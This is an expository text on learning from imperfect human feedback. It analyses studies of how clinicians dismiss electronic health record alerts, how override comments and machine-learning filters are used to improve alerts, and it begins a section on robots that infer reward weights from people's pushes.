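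Over 20 months, the alert appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 doctors, who dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 13.2% of all the alerts in under one second, 56.9% in under two and 72.5% in under three. Most people would need about four seconds to read just one of the alert's sentences, an 18-word statement of how often catheters cause infections. The average response time fell from 5.90 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert to 2.43 seconds the sixtieth time.

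Some of that fall may not come from individual doctors dismissing the alert faster. The average doctor saw the alert 57 times, so many never reached a sixtieth exposure, and those who did may have been quicker from the start. Giving a reason also takes longer than clicking "dismiss". If doctors gave reasons more often on early exposures, the average would drop even if each dismissal took as long as before.

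To measure habit, Wang and colleagues borrowed a formula from psychological models of learning:

H(t+1) = H(t) + α × (action − H(t))

H is the strength of the doctor's habit of dismissing, from 0 to 1. The action is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and α (alpha) sets how fast the habit forms. Each dismissal moves H a fixed fraction of the way to 1, and each answer moves it the same fraction of the way back to 0. H starts at 0 for every doctor because none had seen this alert before.

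With α = 0.05, the first dismissal raises H to 0.05 and the second to 0.0975. H reaches about 0.51 after 14 dismissals in a row and 0.90 after 45. A single answer then lowers it to 0.855, and it takes eight more dismissals to raise it above 0.90 again. After 14 dismissals, H is 0.13 if α = 0.01 and 0.77 if α = 0.1. The researchers ran their analysis with all three values of α.

They then tested whether H predicted the next dismissal, using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. They adjusted for the doctor's past exposure to the alert, the patient's age and length of stay, ward rounds, the day of the week and other factors. They also gave each doctor a separate baseline, known as a *fixed effect*, so the analysis compared each doctor when H was high with the same doctor when H was low.

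Higher H predicted dismissal. The odds of dismissal probably about doubled with each rise of one standard deviation in H. The paper reports the increase as "0.642 to 0.810 times", which could be read as 64% to 81%, but these figures are probably logarithms of odds ratios. In the results by rank, the confidence intervals are symmetrical around the estimates, as they would be for logarithms, and multiplying those estimates by the standard deviation of H gives values between 0.5 and 1.0. On either reading, a doctor who would otherwise dismiss 91% of alerts would dismiss 94% to 96% of them.

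The association held at every rank, from first-year interns to senior specialists. The estimate was largest for interns and least certain for fellows, who are in specialist training.

### Habit or settled opinion

H is an average of a doctor's past dismissals, weighted toward recent ones. Past dismissals unsurprisingly predict future ones, and habit is only one possible reason. A doctor may instead have read the alert carefully, decided it was useless, and dismissed it ever since.

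The fixed effects deal with part of this. If a doctor thought the alert useless from the first day and never changed their mind, that opinion is part of the doctor's baseline and cannot create a link between H and dismissal. In a related model, lasting differences between doctors accounted for about 72% of the variation in dismissal that the other factors left unexplained. These differences could reflect opinions, the doctor's role in caring for catheters, or habits from earlier jobs.

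But fixed effects cannot remove an opinion that forms over time. A doctor might read the alert for three patients, find that it never adds anything to what the ward staff already know, and stop answering it. H would then rise from zero, dismissals would become more common and response times would shorten, just as they would if a habit were forming. Unlike habitual dismissals, though, this doctor's dismissals are good evidence about the alert.

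The way the alert worked also tied past dismissals to future ones. After a doctor dismissed an alert, the next one was often for the same patient, and the reason for the dismissal probably still applied. If the doctor had answered instead, the next alert was more likely to be for someone else. The researchers adjusted for how many alerts each doctor had received for each patient, which removes some of this effect but probably not all.

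Response times give the habit explanation only modest support. H predicted very fast dismissals worst, although it should predict them best if it measures automatic behaviour. With α = 0.1, its correlation was 0.42 with dismissal of any speed, 0.27 with dismissal in under three seconds and 0.08 with dismissal in under one second. Some weakening is expected, because dismissal within a second also depends on the computer and on where the mouse is. Doctors with higher H did respond faster, but when the researchers compared each doctor only with themselves, the estimated effect halved and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

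Wang and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect. They suggest changing the look of the alert from time to time to break the habit. This could also test whether doctors are dismissing the alert out of habit, since a new look should disrupt an automatic response but not a considered opinion. A hospital could also keep the look and make the alert more accurate. Doctors who were judging the alert would then answer it more often, while those acting from habit would keep dismissing it.

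### Dismissals that mean "not now"

The catheter alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record, for whatever reason. A doctor who opened it to check a blood result could dismiss the alert and deal with the catheter later. If that doctor opened the record ten times and answered on the tenth, the log would show nine dismissals and one answer. If every doctor did this, the dismissal rate would be 90%, almost the same as the actual rate, even though every alert would eventually get an answer.

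The 1,874 patients had about 35 alerts each, and doctors answered 5,813 alerts, about three per patient. An answer therefore probably silenced the alert only for a time or only for the doctor who gave it. Some patients may have had many answered alerts and others none, but the 91.2% of alerts left unanswered does not show that doctors neglected the catheters.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* provides more direct evidence because it studied an alert that let users say why they were not acting. The alert warned of high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and chose "remind me next visit" for another 182. In 650 of the 742 overrides (88%), clinicians said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some of them may have picked whatever option closed the window fastest, but if the stated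 reasons are accurate, most of the overrides postponed a decision rather than rejecting the advice.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Ancker and colleagues found no decline in responses to new reminders, and Wang and colleagues found that dismissals lead to more dismissals. These results are compatible, partly because the formula for H levels off. A clinician who has dismissed thousands of similar reminders is already near the maximum, so one more can barely raise H. If the habit attaches to pop-ups in general, the response rate to new reminders should stay flat.

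If the habit of dismissing messages forms separately for each one, acceptance should have fallen after every launch, but the New York study could have missed that drop. It included reminders that at least ten clinicians had seen five or more times, and five straight dismissals raise H only to 0.23 when α = 0.05.

The New York study could also have missed a slow decline. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors and 2.7 million drug alerts at a Seoul hospital for 18 months after a new system went live. The override rate began to rise at about month 12, and doctors' rates averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

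One randomised trial did find the decline that desensitisation predicts. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), 178 physicians received alerts about patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial, and their response rate fell by 2.7% per time period over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues describe this as 2.7% a week, but Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives the period as two weeks and the starting rate as about 50%. Two weeks fits better, because eighteen drops of 2.7% take 50% down to about 31%, within the reported final range of 30% to 40%, while 36 drops would take it to 19%. The physicians received only 907 alerts between them, about five each, so repetition of this alert alone seems unlikely to have worn them out.

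The best evidence that people grow numb to alerts in general comes from *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022). The study followed one alert, which appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, through 55,649 visits to 418 physicians at a Los Angeles health system. For well over a year, physicians responded to it at a steady rate of 50% to 60%. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts per visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2, and responses to the depression alert began to decline gradually.

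Physicians' response rates depended most on how many alerts (excluding drug alerts) they had seen in the previous 90 days. After adjustment, physicians responded 39% of the time if they had seen fewer than 125 and 20% if they had seen more than 720. The odds ratios barely changed when Murad and colleagues gave each physician a separate baseline, so the pattern is not only due to unresponsive physicians working in places with many alerts. Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. The response rate was 35% with no other alerts and 30% with three or more, and the difference was clear only among physicians with a moderate number of recent alerts.

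This pattern would explain why new reminders in New York showed no decline of their own. It does not show whether the 90-day effect comes from habit or from a growing, and perhaps justified, belief that alerts are not worth reading.

### What counts as fatigue

Researchers rarely define alert fatigue in a way that can be measured. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that did, using the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve of the reviews reported how many alerts fired and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

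Ray and colleagues propose to measure fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences on how people respond. An appropriate response can be an override, so correctly dismissing a bad alert does not count as fatigue. They describe the proposal as hypothetical and say it needs testing.

The measure takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge the responses against the charts. It also requires a baseline from before the fatigue set in, which a hospital that has used pop-ups for fifteen years no longer has. A learning system needs an estimate of how often people read alerts now, which this measure doesn't provide. A doctor who has never read an alert shows no decline, and so no fatigue by this measure, but that doctor's dismissals are as uninformative as those of a colleague who stopped reading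 last month.

Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If the rates are similar, fatigue is a likely cause, but if they differ, people are probably still judging the alerts. The 2014 outpatient study had mixed results on this test, with nearly equal override rates for allergy and kidney alerts but a clearly lower rate for interaction alerts.

Interviews can reveal distinctions that logs don't show. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. The doctors described three ways of failing to engage with an alert. Sometimes they did not notice it, sometimes they recognised it from its title, colour or layout and dismissed it without reading further, and sometimes they found it so hard to interpret that they gave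 up.

Doctors consistently found only the hard alerts tiring. Many saw quick recognition as efficient, and a few said that an alert they dismissed at once had still reminded them of something useful. A doctor who clicks quickly may therefore know exactly what the alert says. Doctors could also be wrong about what an alert says, since some look alike. One said that allergy and interaction alerts take a little longer to tell apart for that reason.

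Several of the doctors' reasons for dismissing alerts had nothing to do with the advice. Some had learned to click through by watching colleagues. Some did not know how to respond and picked an option that seemed sensible. Others were entering an order for a senior doctor and did not feel free to change it, so the override reflects the senior doctor's intentions. One assumed that an alert with a "not now" button could not be very important.

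These accounts rely on the memories of 20 volunteers, and people are bad at reporting what they do automatically. Newton and colleagues did not compare the accounts with logs, but they recommend using both, because neither override rates nor response times can distinguish quick recognition from inattention.

### Signs that someone considered the alert

A learner with access to the log can still do better than counting clicks, starting with response times. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient pop-ups and 39% of outpatient ones in under three seconds. The number of pop-ups is an unlikely reason, since the median clinician saw only 12 a month. Alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the others.

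Response time also depends on how much input an alert requires. At Duke, inpatient alerts that needed one click took just over two seconds, and those that needed a typed or menu reply took about seven. People also respond faster once they are used to an alert. When clinics introduced an alert for high blood pressure, the median response time was 10 seconds for the first two months, then fell to 6 and stayed there. A learner should therefore compare a person's response time with those of people who have seen the same alert about as often.

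An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of a dismissal could add to the evidence. In the click-through hospital from the first section, h = 0.8 and a dismissal favours "the alert was wrong" by only 1.2 to 1. Suppose half of the dismissals by people who read the alert last more than five seconds, but only 5% of unread dismissals do. A slow dismissal then favours "wrong" by 2.7 to 1 and a fast one by 1.1 to 1. The gain depends on knowing those two percentages. If most readers recognise the alert at a glance, slow dismissals are rare and fast ones come from both readers and non-readers.

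Responses that vary with an alert's content may be a better sign of attention than response speed. The depression alert in Los Angeles displayed the patient's questionnaire score at the top, and the odds of a response rose by about 5% with each extra point. People who click without reading can't react to a displayed score, but physicians may have already known how ill their patients were, so the pattern doesn't prove that they read the alert. A designer could test this by varying details that appear only in the alert.

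A learner should give little weight to repeated overrides of the same alert. In the New York logs, if a clinician overrode a drug alert and it came up again for the same patient, the clinician overrode it again 99.9% of the time. The second override was nearly certain, so it adds almost no information. A learner that treated the 35 catheter alerts for an average Singapore patient as 35 independent pieces of evidence would be badly overconfident. It should group the alerts by doctor and patient and look mainly at the first response and at any change of response. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder accepted a later repeat 12% of the time. Such a reversal usually requires a change in the patient or in the clinician's attention.

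The timing of an alert within a session or shift may also help a learner interpret a dismissal, although the evidence for this is mostly doctors' own accounts. Newton and colleagues' interviewees were quick to dismiss alerts that appeared as they opened a chart, because they had opened it for another reason. They also reported more fatigue late at night, during ward rounds, at the end of a shift and at the very start of one, when they did not yet know the patients. A learner could compare how the same doctors respond to the same type of alert at different hours. If they dismiss it more often at the end of a shift, and the patients are no different, the learner should give those late dismissals less weight, because the alert has not become worse.

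## Learning from hospital override logs: reading comments and predicting clicks

Response times and shift patterns give only indirect hints about what a clinician thought of an alert. Many alert windows ask why the clinician overrode the alert, so the log may contain the clinician's own explanation. Hospitals have used these explanations to find alert rules that do not work. Researchers have also tried training models on millions of clicks, without the explanations, to predict which alerts clinicians will override so that the software can stop showing them.

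### Finding broken rules through complaints

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, noticed that some override comments were angry. Several of the alerts that prompted them turned out to be faulty. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then tested whether comments could be used to find faulty alerts systematically.

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules in the network's software triggered at least one alert, and 120 of those rules had at least ten typed comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if at least one of its alerts should not have appeared under the rule's stated logic. It counted as improvable if it worked as written but did not account for an important fact in the chart. The review found 62 broken rules,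 13 improvable ones and 45 sound ones, so at least a quarter of the 282 rules were faulty.

One broken rule concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The alert was meant to appear if potassium was below 3.0 or if the patient had not had a potassium test in 90 days. One clinician typed "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is the chemical symbol for potassium). Another complained that the alert reported no test when the patient had had one. The investigators found that the potassium field sometimes held a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that blood cells had burst and spoiled the sample. The rule fired on these words even if the patient's potassium had not been low. The network changed the rule to require a number below 3.0, and the alert went from 977 appearances a week to 474. (Taken literally, the new rule also drops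 the reminder for patients with no recent test, in which case part of the fall came from alerts that the network had originally wanted.)

The comments pointed to the potassium field, whereas clicks alone would have shown only that clinicians were rejecting the alert. The repair kept the warning for patients whose potassium really was low. Clinicians also typed "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" in response to an alert that recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who already took one. The rule missed carvedilol because the drug database listed it as an "alpha/beta blocker", a class the rule did not include. Another rule recommended blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and did not need the tests. Excluding the eye drops did not significantly reduce the number of alerts, so the fault was probably rare, even though clinicians complained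 about it loudly.

The 120 rules had 36,369 comments between them. A hospital with few staff cannot investigate that many, so Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the rules to put the faulty ones first:

| Ranking method | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments per alert | 0.487 | 8 |
| Share of comments with annoyed wording | 0.723 | 16 |
| Share of comments flagged by a naive Bayes classifier | 0.738 | 17 |

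The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and puts about 12 faulty rules in the top 20. Ranking rules by their number of comments did slightly worse than random, though the difference in AUC is small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians also comment on alerts from sound rules, for example to record that a patient declined a vaccine, so the number of comments is weak evidence of whether a rule works.

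For the second method, the researchers listed words, phrases and punctuation that suggested frustration. They searched the comments for these, added other telling expressions they found, and removed those that matched too many calm comments. The third method, a naive Bayes classifier, needed more work. A person labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and the classifier learned how much more often each word, or pair of neighbouring words, appeared in one group than in the other. It then multiplied these likelihood ratios as if the words were independent. The classifier did only slightly better than the word list, and the network decided it was not worth the effort. Instead, the team that maintains the alerts began to receive a daily email with every comment, with the annoyed ones highlighted.

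These scores are partly circular, because the reviewer also used the comments to decide which rules were broken. A broken rule would count as sound if nobody mentioned the fault, and the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments got no review. The standard for "broken" was also low, since a rule that misfired once in 50 sampled alerts counted the same as one that misfired every time.

Language models have since made it easier to read comments. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, clinicians typed 85,886 of them in a year. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had GPT-4 and two physicians separately summarise 3,919 comments about eight alerts. Five experts then rated the summaries without knowing who had written them. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 scored 3.4 for completeness and the physicians scored 2.7. GPT-4 and the physicians scored similarly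 on clarity, accuracy and usefulness. The study did not test whether the summaries led anyone to repair an alert. A summary also cannot show that a complaint is true. In the digoxin case, confirming the complaint took someone with access to the rule and the laboratory records.

### What the stated reasons are worth

Most overrides come with no useful comment. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians typed an explanation for only 18 of 496 overrides, and in six of those they wrote that another clinician had recommended the drug. In the two Saudi hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, under 0.5% of overrides had typed text, and most of those entries were the meaningless strings mentioned earlier.

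A menu of ready-made reasons produces more answers, but not necessarily better ones. Of the 4.2 million overrides in the Saudi hospitals, 37.7% were marked "no overridden reason selected". Another 43.3% were marked "physician approved override", which only repeats that someone overrode the alert. Clinicians chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so they must have chosen it for other types of alert at least 19,510 times.

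For *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), Wright, McEvoy and colleagues collected a year of data from ten US healthcare organisations. Clinicians overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts and gave a reason for about 2 million of these overrides. The menus of reasons had between 3 and 100 options. The researchers sorted the 177 different reasons across all menus into twelve categories. The table shows seven of these categories and what each would imply if the clinician meant it.

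| Category | Share of reasons | Implication for the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | Right, and the clinician is managing the danger |
| Not clinically significant | 20% | Wrong, or too trivial to show |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% | Right about the risk, but the drug is still worth using |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 6% | Probably wrong for this patient |
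| Dose adjusted | 5% | Right, and the clinician acted on it |
| Not related to interactions | 4% | None, since the reason cannot apply |
| Agreement, though overridden | 0.6% | Right, and the clinician plans to follow it |

Taken at face value, only about a quarter of the reasons suggest that the alert was wrong, while 45% suggest that the clinician accepted the warning and dealt with the danger some other way. But the percentages depend heavily on the menus. One organisation, which required a reason for every override, supplied two thirds of the data, and half of the organisations did not offer "will monitor". Clinicians can also easily forget a precaution they promised when choosing a reason from the menu. Only one organisation let them order the precaution from within the alert, and only for a few interactions. Otherwise, they had to place a separate order afterwards.

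Seven of the ten organisations offered reasons that could not apply to an interaction alert, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", usually because the same menu served every type of alert. Clinicians picked such reasons 84,911 times. These options work like the catch trials in the first section, because someone who picks one is almost certainly not choosing with care. But 4% is only a minimum for careless answers, because a clinician who always clicks the top item will go unnoticed if that item is plausible.

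Overrides of the blood-pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* mostly postponed a decision. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, often before the doctor was ready to decide anything. One doctor typed, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Accepting the alert was not a final decision either, because the doctor still had to sign the orders. Doctors placed the suggested blood test in 28% of alerts and signed about a third of those orders, so only about 9% of alerts led directly to a test. In four other cases, doctors seem to have signed a drug order by mistake.

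Yet the alert worked. In the randomised trial that tested it, half of the doctors saw the alert, and for the rest the software only recorded when it would have appeared. Doctors who saw it acted in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the other group, and their patients' blood pressure fell significantly more. Many doctors had apparently dismissed the window and then placed the order themselves, so these cases would look like failures in a log of clicks.

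### Training a filter to predict clicks

A filter predicts how likely a clinician is to accept an alert and hides the alert if the probability is too low. Siru Liu and colleagues built the best-documented example in 2022. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that their data covered 3.5 million medication alerts to 8,270 clinicians at one American university medical centre. Liu's team compared five kinds of model, and gradient-boosted trees did best. This method adds together many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

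The researchers set the cut-off so that the filter would keep at least 99% of the alerts that clinicians had accepted. For the best model, this meant hiding any alert with a predicted chance of acceptance below 6%. In the test data, the filter would have hidden 294,871 alerts, or 54.1%, including 430 that clinicians had accepted. By these figures, clinicians would have accepted about 19% of the alerts they still saw, compared with about 9% without the filter.

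The filter hid only 430 accepted alerts out of almost 48,000, but that error rate doesn't reflect whether clinicians were right to override the other 294,441 alerts it hid. If one in ten of those overrides was a mistake, the filter would have hidden about 29,000 warnings that deserved attention. Reviewers in many hospitals have found higher rates of mistaken overrides.

*Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* took a similar approach with a much smaller set of 6,453 prescriptions at a Taiwanese medical centre. Its neural network predicted physicians' responses correctly 89% of the time. Graafsma and colleagues reviewed ten studies of artificial intelligence for medication alerts, including these two. Only two of the ten systems had gone into use, and neither was a filter trained on clicks. None of the studies tested its model on data from another institution, so it is unclear whether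 a filter trained on one hospital's data would work at another.

Clinicians can't see why an alert was hidden, so Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, tried to turn predictions into rules that people could check. They used 2,991,823 alerts of 139 types at Vanderbilt, where clinicians had accepted 12.3% of them. The model used 2,689 facts about the patient, the clinician and the setting. Its AUC was 0.919. Its accuracy of 91.2% is less impressive, since a model that always predicted an override would be right 87.7% of the time.

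The researchers then used three techniques to extract simple rules, such as "if the patient is in hospice care, the clinician is unlikely to accept a breast cancer screening alert". A rule became a candidate only if clinicians had rejected more than 98% of the alerts it covered and it would remove less than 40% of that type of alert. There also had to be enough data to make it more than 50% likely that the true acceptance rate was at most 2%. In the researchers' example, clinicians accept 16 of 1,000 screening alerts for hospice patients. If every acceptance rate was equally plausible beforehand, that probability is 78%, so the rule would pass.

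Of the 1,727 candidates that passed, 76 matched changes that Vanderbilt had already made, fully or in part, and clinical staff endorsed another 20 in interviews. One match concerned an alert against giving anti-inflammatory painkillers during pregnancy. Clinicians seldom accepted it on the postpartum ward, where patients had already given birth, and Vanderbilt had switched it off there in August 2020. This repair resembles the digoxin one, but it came from clicks instead of comments.

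The 96 helpful rules would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3%. Two alert types account for 92% of that reduction, reminders to confirm that an arriving patient was in bed and reminders to finish reviewing the medications a patient took at home. Both concern hospital routine, so we can't conclude much from this result about whether the method can safely reduce warnings about dangerous drugs.

Matching past changes is also a weaker test than it seems. Vanderbilt's committee met every month to review alerts with low acceptance rates, so its decisions may have been based on the same clicks the model used. Liu and colleagues say they do not know how the changes would affect patients.

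### Two wards that look the same

As the first section showed, useless alerts and unread ones can produce the same override rate, so a filter trained on clicks may hide both. The fairly competent readers in that section dismiss 95% of the wrong alerts they read and 10% of the right ones. Suppose such doctors work on two wards. On the first, every alert is wrong and the doctors read 80% of them, so they accept 4.0% of alerts (0.80 × 0.05). On the second, 90% of alerts are right, but the doctors habitually dismiss pop-ups and read only 5%, so they accept 4.1% (0.05 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05)). A filter that hides alerts with an acceptance rate below 6% would hide the alerts on both wards.

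More data does not solve this. Suppose doctors dismiss the same warning 100 times in a row, each time independently. If they read 20% of alerts, this is overwhelming evidence that the warning is usually wrong, because they would have accepted about 18 of the 100 if the warnings were right. But if they read only 1%, the evidence favours "wrong" by just 2.3 to 1. The filter cannot distinguish these cases without information about attention, such as how long doctors spent on earlier alerts.

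There is a good case for hiding the second ward's alerts if the hospital can't change how the ward responds. Hiding them loses only about four useful responses per 100 alerts, and doctors may pay more attention to the alerts that remain. But redesigning the alert or training the staff could raise that number to as many as 81, and hiding the alerts makes the ward's poor response harder to notice. The case for hiding them also assumes that a dismissed alert has no effect, which was false of the blood-pressure alert.

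This happened with an alert at Vanderbilt about patients who had screened positive for suicidal thoughts. Clinicians who logged in under one psychiatric consultation department rarely accepted it, so the model suggested hiding it from them. The experts refused, saying that the department a clinician chose at login had no bearing on whether the alert was appropriate, and that the clinicians might need retraining. They also rejected a suggestion to stop reminding nurses at one adult hospital to record children's weights, since low acceptance there could mean staff needed more teaching.

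At the Mayo Clinic, nurses overrode 98% of a similar alert about suicidal thoughts, but the experts there blamed the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list triggered it, even if the patient had come in for something else. Nurses also had no way to act from within the alert window. The logs at both hospitals showed that staff rarely accepted an important alert, but the panel at the other hospital thought the staff needed to change.

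### After an alert goes silent

Once a filter hides an alert, clinicians can no longer respond to it, so the log stops providing evidence about whether the filter was right. Suppose the filter permanently hides any alert that nobody on a ward accepts in its first 20 appearances. An alert that clinicians would accept 10% of the time has a 12% chance of being hidden this way (0.9 to the power of 20), and these mistakes accumulate because the filter can't correct them. A useless alert that happens to get an early acceptance stays on the screen and collects more overrides, which could show a learner that it is useless.

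Retraining the filter on newer data does not fix this. The new log contains only the alerts that the old filter let through, so the model's predictions about the rest have to rely on older records or similar cases. Liu and colleagues ran into part of this problem at Vanderbilt when they checked their 1,727 candidate rules against alerts from 2023 and found no alerts for 702 of them. Vanderbilt had retired the alerts behind 425 of these rules and probably changed the logic behind the other 277. The changes may well have been right, but Vanderbilt could not use later clicks to confirm that.

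Old clicks can also become misleading because medical practice changes. In April 2023, a Mayo Clinic alert about infection precautions suddenly drew many more overrides. Technical staff found no fault in its logic or change to the software, but the rise came at about the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. A filter trained before then would have learned how staff responded under the old policy. A filter also changes how many alerts clinicians see. Physicians in Los Angeles responded more often when they had seen fewer alerts in recent months, so if a filter removes half of all alerts, clinicians might become willing to accept some of the ones it hides.

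One remedy is to keep showing a small random sample of the alerts the filter would hide. If it would hide 1,000 alerts a month, the hospital could show 50 of them, and the learner could count each response 20 times to represent the whole group. If clinicians would accept 10% of these alerts, there is only a 0.5% chance that they would accept none of the 50. Clinicians would be interrupted 50 more times a month, probably uselessly in most cases. The sample would supply the missing data, but clinicians who habitually dismiss alerts without reading them would dismiss these too.

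### Checks and better labels

The most common safeguard is to use clicks only to decide which alerts people should examine. This can be manageable even in a large hospital system because a few alerts often cause most of the trouble. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic produced nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff discussed the eight whose numbers were stable and found that four existed to meet regulatory requirements, so the clinic could not simply remove them. The panel also found a problem that no click log would have revealed. Another of the eight alerts, which clinicians overrode 99% of the time, appeared when physicians began checking a patient's home medications before the pharmacists had finished their part.

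Expert selection of alerts has also done well in at least one trial that measured more than clicks. Graafsma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Bakker and colleagues in intensive care units, which switched on only the interaction alerts relevant there. The number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. Showing fewer alerts therefore need not make treatment riskier, at least when experts choose them for medical relevance.

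Hospitals can also exempt the most serious alerts from filtering, whatever the click rate. Vanderbilt's committee was divided about the value of an alert that prompted doctors to offer naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, when they renewed a prescription. It kept the alert because Tennessee law strongly encourages doctors to prescribe the drug. Exemptions limit the harm a filter can do, but they don't make people read the exempt alerts. They also depend on a sound severity list, because a hospital that marks every alert as critical can't filter any of them.

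Another approach is to replace the click with a different label. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, warns that models trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. Its method uses earlier doses in the patient's record to establish whether the patient tolerates the drug. If the patient does, the allergy alert is probably a false alarm, whether or not the doctor read it. This works well for allergies because the record often contains the answer. It would be harder to apply to drug interactions that cause harm slowly or rarely.

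Other systems learn from pharmacists. Graafsma and colleagues describe a model by Balestra and colleagues that predicts which drug orders will need a pharmacist to intervene. The model caught 99% of these orders, but only 9% of the orders it flagged needed intervention. Pharmacists usually check an order more carefully than a hurried doctor reads a pop-up, although they have habits and blind spots too.

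MedAware, a commercial system, looks for likely prescribing errors instead of predicting clicks. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel it produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the older software and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". The second figure is misleading unless it means changes per alert. In the data from Graafsma and colleagues' review, 43% of MedAware's alerts led to a change, compared with 5.3% of the older system's. But MedAware produced only 0.4 alerts per 100 prescriptions, compared with 37.1 for the older system, so it led to about 0.2 changes per 100 prescriptions and the older system led to about 2.0. Many of the older system's changes may have been trivial, but a hospital that kept only MedAware could lose some useful ones.

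Patient injuries are hard to use as a label because they are rare and have many causes, as the intensive care studies showed. A more practical measure is whether showing an alert changes what clinicians do. The blood-pressure trial measured this and found a difference of 15 percentage points in recommended actions, a figure that includes doctors who dismissed the window and acted later. A hospital could run similar comparisons for its common alerts and hide those that make no difference, after checking that staff haven't just stopped reading them. A trial of warnings about rare and dangerous drug combinations would need a very large number of patients, and few hospitals would agree to withhold those warnings at random.

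## Pushing a robot arm: intended and accidental changes

Inattention is less of a problem when a system learns from pushes on a robot arm than when it learns from clicks on hospital alerts, which people may not have read. Pushing a moving machine takes effort, and people rarely do it without looking. But a push changes several things about the robot's movement at once, and the person may have meant to change only one of them.

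Researchers at UC Berkeley and Rice University studied this problem in experiments first published in 2017 and 2018, which Losey and colleagues later reported together. In most of the tests, a robot arm carries a cup to a table badly. It might hold the cup so high that it would break if dropped, or at an angle that would spill the coffee. A person standing next to the arm then pushes it.

Most robots at the time treated such a push as a disturbance. Under *impedance control*, the standard method, the arm behaves as if a spring connected it to its planned path. It gives way while the person pushes, which makes contact safer, and returns to the path when they let go. Someone who wants the cup lower therefore has to keep pressing for the whole trip. Losey and colleagues instead treated a push as evidence that the robot had planned its path with the wrong reward function.

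### From a push to new weights

Their reward model has two parts:

reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ (phi) is a list of features, such as the cup's height and tilt, and θ (theta) is the list of weights the person gives them. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The second part is a penalty for the person's effort. In it, u is the push, measured as the torque it puts on the robot's joints, and λ (lambda) sets how much the person dislikes pushing. The person knows θ, but the robot has only an estimate of it.

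The effort penalty accounts for the fact that people would rather not push at all. Someone who wants the cup 20 centimetres lower may press it down by five and expect the robot to do the rest. With the penalty in its model, the robot can infer the right direction from a small push without assuming that the push ended at the ideal height.

A push lasts a moment, but the features describe a whole path. The robot therefore estimates the path that the person had in mind:

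intended path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times. A⁻¹ spreads the push over the earlier and later parts of the path, and μ (mu) sets the size of the change. This is like pulling one point of a stretched elastic band. The neighbouring points move too, while the ends stay where they are.

The robot then adds up each feature along both paths. Let ΔΦ be the total for the intended path minus the total for the planned one. Using the noisily rational model, the robot assumes that people tend to push toward paths with a higher reward. After some approximations, the best new weights after a push are those that maximise

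θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

The first term favours weights under which the intended path beats the planned one by a wide margin. The second term keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The effort penalty has dropped out because it does not depend on the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

θ_new = θ_old + α ΔΦ

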